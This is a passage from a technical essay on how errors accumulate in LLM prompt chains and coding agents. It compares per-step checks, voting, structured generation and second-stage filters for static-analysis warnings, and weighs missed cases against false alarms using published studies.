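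The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored each addition relative to the previous total, so an old mistake didn't make the next answer count as wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even to very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at that point with an error-free history.

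Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, removing the old answers from the prompt helped, while telling them to check their work helped only partly.

PerfSense could be vulnerable to the same effect, because GPT-3.5 doesn't reason privately before it answers and PerfSense keeps its notes for later prompts. A stronger model might be less affected by the mere presence of errors, but it would still have trouble if the only description of something was in a note that was wrong. PerfSense sends the source code along with the notes, which at least gives the model a chance to notice a contradiction.

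### Most wrong steps do no harm

In real programming, qⁿ can greatly underestimate the chance of success. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 attempts by four open-weight models to fix problems in existing software. The researchers used a language model to extract every checkable claim about the task, such as what a function returns or what the bug report requires. An attempt contained 191 such claims on average, and at least 9.6% were false. If success required every claim to be true, the chance of success would be 0.904¹⁹¹, or about one in 200 million, but the models solved between 43% and 64% of the tasks.

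Of the successful attempts, 96.7% contained at least one false claim. Sometimes the agent corrected itself later, and sometimes its solution didn't depend on the claim.

The researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect solutions to one or more false claims. In one case, the false claim was that the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. To test such links, the researchers corrected the claim just before the agent submitted its work. The agent then fixed the related fault in 89.0% of cases, which is strong evidence that the claim had caused it. These corrections solved only about 12% of the failed tasks, because other faults often remained or the tests didn't cover the corrected behaviour.

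Claims about existing code were false more than twice as often as claims about the requirements (13.5% versus 5.5%). PerfSense's intermediate notes mostly describe existing code, so checking those descriptions would probably catch more errors than having the model restate the question.

When agents fail, they often make the decisive error early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by agents using seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In half of the attempts, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. People identified these points in hindsight, so an agent that "never recovered" might have done so with help. Still, a check that waits for an obvious symptom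 will often come too late.

Errors can also spread from one task to later ones. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), agents develop the same software through a series of milestones, and one early mistake could cause test failures in dozens of later milestones. The most common root cause, at about 57% of the recorded events, was implementing the right change incorrectly.

### What checking each step changes

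A check between steps can stop an error from reaching the next step, but its value depends on how many errors it catches and how many correct answers it rejects. The table continues the example of ten steps that are each 95% reliable. The check is a separate call to a model. If it rejects an answer, the system retries that step once and accepts the new answer without review.

| Check on each step | Step is right | All ten are right | Average model calls |
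|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 60% | 10 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors and rejects no correct answers | 98.8% | 89% | 20 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors but rejects 20% of correct answers | 97.9% | 80% | 22 |
| Vote until one answer leads by 2 | 99.7% | 97% | 22 |
| Vote until one answer leads by 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 33 |

The voting figures use a formula from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The system asks the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each answer is independent and right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the winner is right with probability

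1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With this method, gpt-4.1-mini solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. It also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's error rate rose to around 10% when its answers exceeded about 700 tokens.

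Voting on every step was probably essential. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the result of a whole sequence of additions helped only slightly. By the end of a sequence, the attempts may have gone wrong in different places, leaving few correct answers to vote for.

This method is much harder to apply to PerfSense. Each move in the puzzle has a definite right answer, and the prompt contains everything needed to find it. Meyerson and colleagues also found that errors rarely overlapped. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. PerfSense's answers, by contrast, varied little between its five runs. If GPT-3.5 misunderstands a setting the same way every time, more votes only make the wrong label look more certain.

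A useful check for PerfSense would need evidence that the model didn't produce. Ordinary software could provide this without another model call. It could confirm that a description retrieved from the documentation belongs to the right setting, which would have caught the memtable description in the sample prompt for the key cache. It could also confirm that a method named by the model exists and that the call graph connects it to the setting.

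### Giving part of the work to ordinary code

A chain doesn't have to use a language model for every step. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of answering questions about Java programs, such as how a user's input reaches a database call. All three used Joern, a program-analysis tool that turns source code into a graph and searches it with a specialised query language.

With direct generation, the model wrote the query itself. With structured generation, it filled in a short form with fields such as the type of search, the starting point and the end point, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. With agentic generation, the model could call five search tools in up to ten steps before writing an answer. Direct and structured generation allowed up to three attempts if something failed.

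Each model attempted 20 questions about two open-source projects, three times per question. The table shows the share of attempts that returned the right result.

| Model | Direct | Structured | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | too many technical failures |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

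Structured generation gave the best results with every model. It helped the larger models most because they always produced a valid form, while the two small models failed to produce one in 35% and 47% of attempts. Qwen 72B improved most on questions about how data moves through a program, where its accuracy rose from 33.3% with direct generation to 71.4%. The form has separate fields for where the data starts and where it ends up, so the model only had to identify those two points.

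The agentic version used about eight times as many tokens as the structured one with Qwen 72B, and it never solved a question that the structured version couldn't. Narasimhan describes three recurring problems: drawing the wrong conclusion from a large set of retrieved results, exploring without reaching an answer, and finding the right result but misreporting it. In 8 of the 60 attempts with Qwen 72B, the agent reached the ten-step limit without answering.

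Accumulating errors could explain some of this. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and if each step were 90% reliable, it would succeed about 60% of the time. But the experiment didn't measure per-step reliability, and a poor choice of tool at the start could have caused most of the failures.

The comparison favours structured generation in two ways. Narasimhan wrote the code that translates the forms, and it covers every question in the test. If a question didn't fit the form, someone would have to extend the form, while an agent could attempt an answer. The scoring was also harder on the agent, which had to write its results as text instead of submitting a query. More lenient scoring raises the agent's result with Qwen 72B from 25% to 35%, still well below the other two methods. The models are old and fairly weak by late-2026 standards, so a current agent would probably do much better,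 and the gap might be smaller.

The result still suggests designing a chain so that the model handles only the parts that require judgement. katIA, for example, uses its third prompt to have Gemini put a finished list into the required format without changing its contents. If the second prompt returned the list in a fixed structure, ordinary code could do the formatting with almost no compute and no risk of losing an item.

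## Missed cases against false alarms

Adding chained retrieval made PerfSense label more settings "sensitive", so it found more of the sensitive ones but also raised more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common sensitive settings are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a tool with recall r and false-alarm rate f examines N items at a base rate of b. It reports rbN real cases and f(1 − b)N false alarms, which gives the precision formula introduced earlier:

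precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

real cases reported / false alarms = (r / f) × (b / (1 − b)).

The first factor describes the tool and the second describes the material it examines. A tool with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% multiplies the odds by four, whatever it examines. Its precision still varies enormously:

| Base rate | Precision |
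|---|---|
| 52%, as in the settings used to test PerfSense | 81% |
| 17% | 45% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

Many tests of security tools contain about as many vulnerable functions as harmless ones, but a repository with 10,000 functions has perhaps 10 vulnerable ones. The tool in the table would find 8 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. If its false-alarm rate were 1%, it would still raise about 100. The rate would have to be about 0.08% for half of its reports to be right, and a balanced test with a few hundred harmless functions is too small to measure a rate that low.

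Some researchers therefore build less balanced tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) uses one with 1,019 vulnerable and 5,032 harmless functions, so 17% are vulnerable, as shown in the table. That is closer to a real scan, but still a far higher share than in most repositories.

Both rates can also change between a test and a real scan. If the harmless functions in a test are repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, they differ by only a line or two, so a tool may wrongly flag them more often than it would ordinary code. The test's false-alarm rate could therefore be too pessimistic. Its recall is more likely to be too optimistic, because the test gives the model the right function, while an agent scanning a codebase has to find it first.

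### PerfSense's recall went down or up, depending on the comparison

Cassandra has 76 sensitive settings and 57 insensitive ones, so each method's false-alarm rate can be calculated from these counts and the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report. The last column applies the formula to a base rate of 15%, the share that Liang and colleagues measured for HBase, assuming that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

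| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision on Cassandra | Precision at a 15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 99.7% | 100% | 57% | 15% |
| PerfSense, code only | 73.4% | 47% | 68% | 22% |
| PerfSense, full version | 82.3% | 60.5% | 64% | 19% |
| PerfSense, "severe" impact only | 27.6% | 14% | 72% | 26% |
| DiagConfig | 38.3% | 7% | 88% | 49% |

ChatGPT's scores are consistent with it answering "sensitive" 664 times out of 665 over five runs and being wrong the one time it answered "insensitive".

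PerfSense's recall was 17 percentage points lower than ChatGPT's, and its false-alarm rate was about 40 points lower. Compared with its own code-only version, the full version had 9 points higher recall and a false-alarm rate 13 or 14 points higher. Whether PerfSense's prompts appear to make GPT-3.5 more or less cautious therefore depends on the comparison, so a claim that prompt chaining "improves recall" needs to name the simpler system it was compared with.

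The "severe" row comes from a pilot in which Wang and colleagues asked the model to grade each setting's impact, for example as severe, medium or low, and counted a setting as sensitive only if the model graded it "severe". Precision rose to 72.41% and recall fell to 27.63%. Those percentages match 21 correct reports out of 29, with 76 sensitive settings in total, so the pilot was presumably a single run on Cassandra.

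This shows that a designer can make PerfSense stricter without changing the model. But the pilot lost a lot of recall to gain 8 points of precision, and DiagConfig did better on both measures. One reason may be that severity isn't the same as certainty. A setting that reliably changes throughput by 6% is sensitive under a 5% threshold, yet a model could reasonably grade its impact as low. Asking the model how likely a setting is to exceed the threshold would fit the task better, though GPT-3.5 might not have estimated that well either.

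### A quiet agent and a noisy one

For PerfSense, fewer false alarms generally came with more missed settings. Two agents that differ in skill or thoroughness don't have to follow that pattern. When Li and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code on their 24 live projects and modules, the agent that gave fewer warnings had a larger number judged real, but it found fewer of the 265 known vulnerabilities.

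| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities found | 165 (62%) | 192 (72%) |
| Warnings on live projects | 44 | 131 |
| Judged real | 35 | 28 |
| Judged false | 9 | 103 |
| Tool calls per warning | 32 | 21 |
| Cost per warning judged real | $3.69 | $8.29 |

The last row shows each agent's total bill for the live projects divided by its number of confirmed findings. Claude Code was cheaper per warning ($1.77 against $2.93), but most of its warnings were wrong.

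The difference in false alarms is far too large to be luck, but the gap of 7 in real findings could easily be chance, because the counts are small and each agent ran only once. The real findings are also unevenly spread. Claude Code made 11 of its 28 in a single multimedia project, gpac, where Codex made 4.

Codex judged which warnings were real, including its own. The researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94% of them, or an estimated 98% after weighting the sample to match the full set, so bias towards its own warnings is unlikely to explain the results.

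Li and colleagues think Codex did better because it put more work into each warning, while Claude Code often reported a suspicious place before confirming that the data could reach it. The tool-call counts are weak evidence for this. Codex made fewer calls in total than Claude Code (1,415 against 2,702), so it made more calls per warning only because it reported fewer warnings. An agent could also raise its calls per warning by leaving out doubtful findings, without investigating any further.

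### What a second check can and can't do

A common remedy for false alarms is to add a second stage that reviews each warning and discards those it considers false. A real flaw now has to get past both stages, so

overall recall = r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the share of all real flaws that the first stage reports and r₂ is the share of those that the second stage keeps. The false-alarm rates multiply in the same way. Take 10,000 functions, 100 of them flawed. The first stage has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the second keeps 90% of the real flaws and 5% of the false alarms:

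| | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 80 | 1,980 | 80% | 4% |
| After the second stage | 72 | 99 | 72% | 42% |

The second stage makes the list about ten times as precise but discards 8 real flaws, and it can't recover the 20 that the first stage missed. Both of its rates have to come from a test on the first stage's actual output. Those warnings include the first stage's mistakes, so they are probably harder to judge than functions picked at random.

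### ZeroFalse: checking CodeQL's warnings

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to classify warnings from CodeQL, a conventional analyser, as real or false alarms. For each warning, the model receives the path that untrusted data takes through the program, the code along that path and a short list of rules for that type of flaw.

They tested ten models on warnings from real Java projects, 23 of them real and 35 false. Their scores are easy to misread. They define recall as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities, but the published numbers only fit if it measures the share of false alarms removed. GPT-5's recall of 0.914, for instance, is 32 out of 35. Precision then shows how many of the discarded warnings really were false. Converted to counts, some of the results are:

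| Model | False alarms removed (of 35) | Real flaws wrongly removed (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

gpt-oss-20b would rank first on "recall" alone, but it discarded more than a fifth of the real flaws. GPT-5 removed nearly as many false alarms and kept all 23 real flaws. That sample is too small to show that GPT-5 never discards real flaws, because a check that wrongly discards 12% of them would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 23.

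Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 0.91 on a standard set of 1,974 short test programs but 0.37 on the real projects. The extra information about each warning helped most models on the real projects. GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.62 with only the warning and some nearby code to 0.96 with the full prompt, while Gemini's fell from 0.62 to 0.37.

A second stage that only reviews the first stage's warnings cannot recover vulnerabilities the first stage missed. In Li and colleagues' study, CodeQL found 22 of 155 known Java vulnerabilities, or 14%. If GPT-5 had reviewed CodeQL's warnings and kept every real one, the combined recall would still have been 14%.

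### Tencent: long functions defeat the check

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested second stages on commercial code from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's own analyser checks every change to its advertising software, and people review every warning. A review takes about 10 minutes, and warnings that the first reviewer calls false get a second review. The test set has 433 warnings (105 real and 328 false) about three types of bug, such as dividing by zero.

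A plain prompt did badly with all four models. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses program analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the error, then has a language model work out whether they can all be true.

| Second stage | Model | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | GPT-4o | 66% | 45% |
| Plain prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 26% |
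| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 25% |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 75% | 98% |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen3-Coder | 79% | 98% |
| LLM4PFA | DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 95% |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 94% |

With LLM4PFA, the models that kept more real bugs tended to remove slightly fewer false alarms, and none reached the 90% recall the company expects. Claude Opus 4 passed that level when prompted to reason step by step instead, but only by leaving three-quarters of the false alarms in place. LineVul, an older detector that doesn't use a large language model, was 76% accurate because it classified every warning as a false alarm, including all 105 real bugs.

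The results may look better than they would in daily use because the researchers excluded warnings whose surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. With those included, more than 90% of warnings are false. If only 10% of warnings were true, the precision of LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would fall from 83% to about 62%, even if it judged the excluded warnings as well as the others.

The warnings that every method misjudged were in long functions, on average 95.6 lines longer than the average for the whole set. These functions also had 21 more conditional statements on average, so the effects of length and complexity are hard to separate. Most of the warnings involved short pieces of code because the analyser looks at little context, and Du, Feng and colleagues say this partly explains the good scores. An agent that traces data across a whole repository would probably send the second stage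 harder cases.

These models are old, and a current one would probably keep more of the bugs. But a later test with GPT-5.5 shows that stronger models still discard real bugs when they make the final decision.

### Letting program analysis make the final decision

A model can confirm a warning by finding one way for the error to happen, but to dismiss the warning it has to rule out every way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver that can write past the end of a 16-entry array. The driver seems to prevent this by rejecting any limit above 16 on the number of entries to write, but the limit is a 64-bit number that can be negative. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check, then becomes 17 when the program shortens it to 32 bits, so the program writes past the end of the array. An earlier language-model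 filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug.

In the EVIDENT system, the language model writes a small program that sets up the relevant part of the driver, rather than deciding itself whether a warning is real. A conventional analyser then examines that program for all possible input values. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the analyser rules out the error and the program passes several checks, such as one that the model hasn't restricted the inputs.

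The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings, 40 of them real bugs. With GPT-5.5, it removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and lost no bugs. Filters in which GPT-5.5 made the decision lost 11 to 18 bugs, but their accuracy was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT's because they removed more false alarms. A gain of 5.5 points is 11 warnings out of 200, so these filters removed at most two extra false alarms for every bug they lost.

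EVIDENT's checks don't prove that the small program preserves every route to the error, and a sample of 40 bugs is too small to rule out that it occasionally loses a real one. It also left at least 36% of the false alarms on the list with each of the four models tested. It is still clearly the better filter for anyone who cares much about missed bugs.

### Reassuring notes get less scrutiny

The second stage often receives the first tool's notes, which can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models both vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, with notes about which safety checks protected each risky operation. Some notes wrongly listed a missing check as present or an existing check as missing.

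The falsely reassuring notes did more damage than the false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they lowered the share of real vulnerabilities detected by 11 percentage points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models usually looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

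Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy when notes were falsely reassuring rose by 12 points after it checked each note in a separate call and was shown which ones had failed. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. A pipeline that passes notes from one stage to the next should therefore check reassurances such as "the caller releases this memory" at least as carefully as warnings.

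### Choosing a threshold from the costs

How cautious a tool should be depends on the cost of a missed case, C_M, and of a false alarm, C_F. If an item has probability p of being real, leaving it out costs pC_M on average and reporting it costs (1 − p)C_F. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Suppose a false alarm wastes 15 minutes and a missed flaw adds 10 hours of later work. The threshold is then 0.25 / 10.25, or about 2.4%, so even a list with a precision of 4% is worth reading. If a missed flaw adds only 45 minutes, the threshold is 25%. The calculation assumes that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first. But Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that developers who see too many false alarms start to ignore valid warnings too.

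A tool that answers only "yes" or "no" doesn't supply p, but the costs can still decide between tools. In an average run on Cassandra, PerfSense misses 13.4 sensitive settings and causes 34.5 unnecessary load tests. DiagConfig misses 47 and causes 4. Testing every setting misses none and causes 57. Measured in load tests, the cheapest choice is:

| Cost of missing a sensitive setting | Cheapest choice |
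|---|---|
| Less than about 0.9 load tests | DiagConfig |
| Between about 0.9 and 1.7 load tests | PerfSense |
| More than about 1.7 load tests | Test every setting |

This leaves out the resources needed to run the tools, which are much greater for DiagConfig. Even so, PerfSense is the best of the three only within a narrow range of how much worse a missed setting is than an unnecessary test. If missing a setting is much worse, testing every setting is better, at least for a program in which more than half of the settings are sensitive. The range would be different where sensitive settings are rarer, because testing everything would waste far more time.

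The same reasoning applies at Tencent, where LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 removed about 308 false alarms and missed about 13 real bugs, or about 24 false alarms removed for each bug missed. If each false alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes to review, that saves four to eight hours per missed bug, but a bug that reaches customers could easily take more time than that to deal with.

Du, Feng and colleagues suggest using the model to replace only one of the two rounds of human review. If a person still reads the warnings that the model dismisses and catches nine in ten of the real bugs among them, overall recall rises from 88% to about 99%. The company saves less time, but a bug gets through only if both the model and the reviewer miss it.
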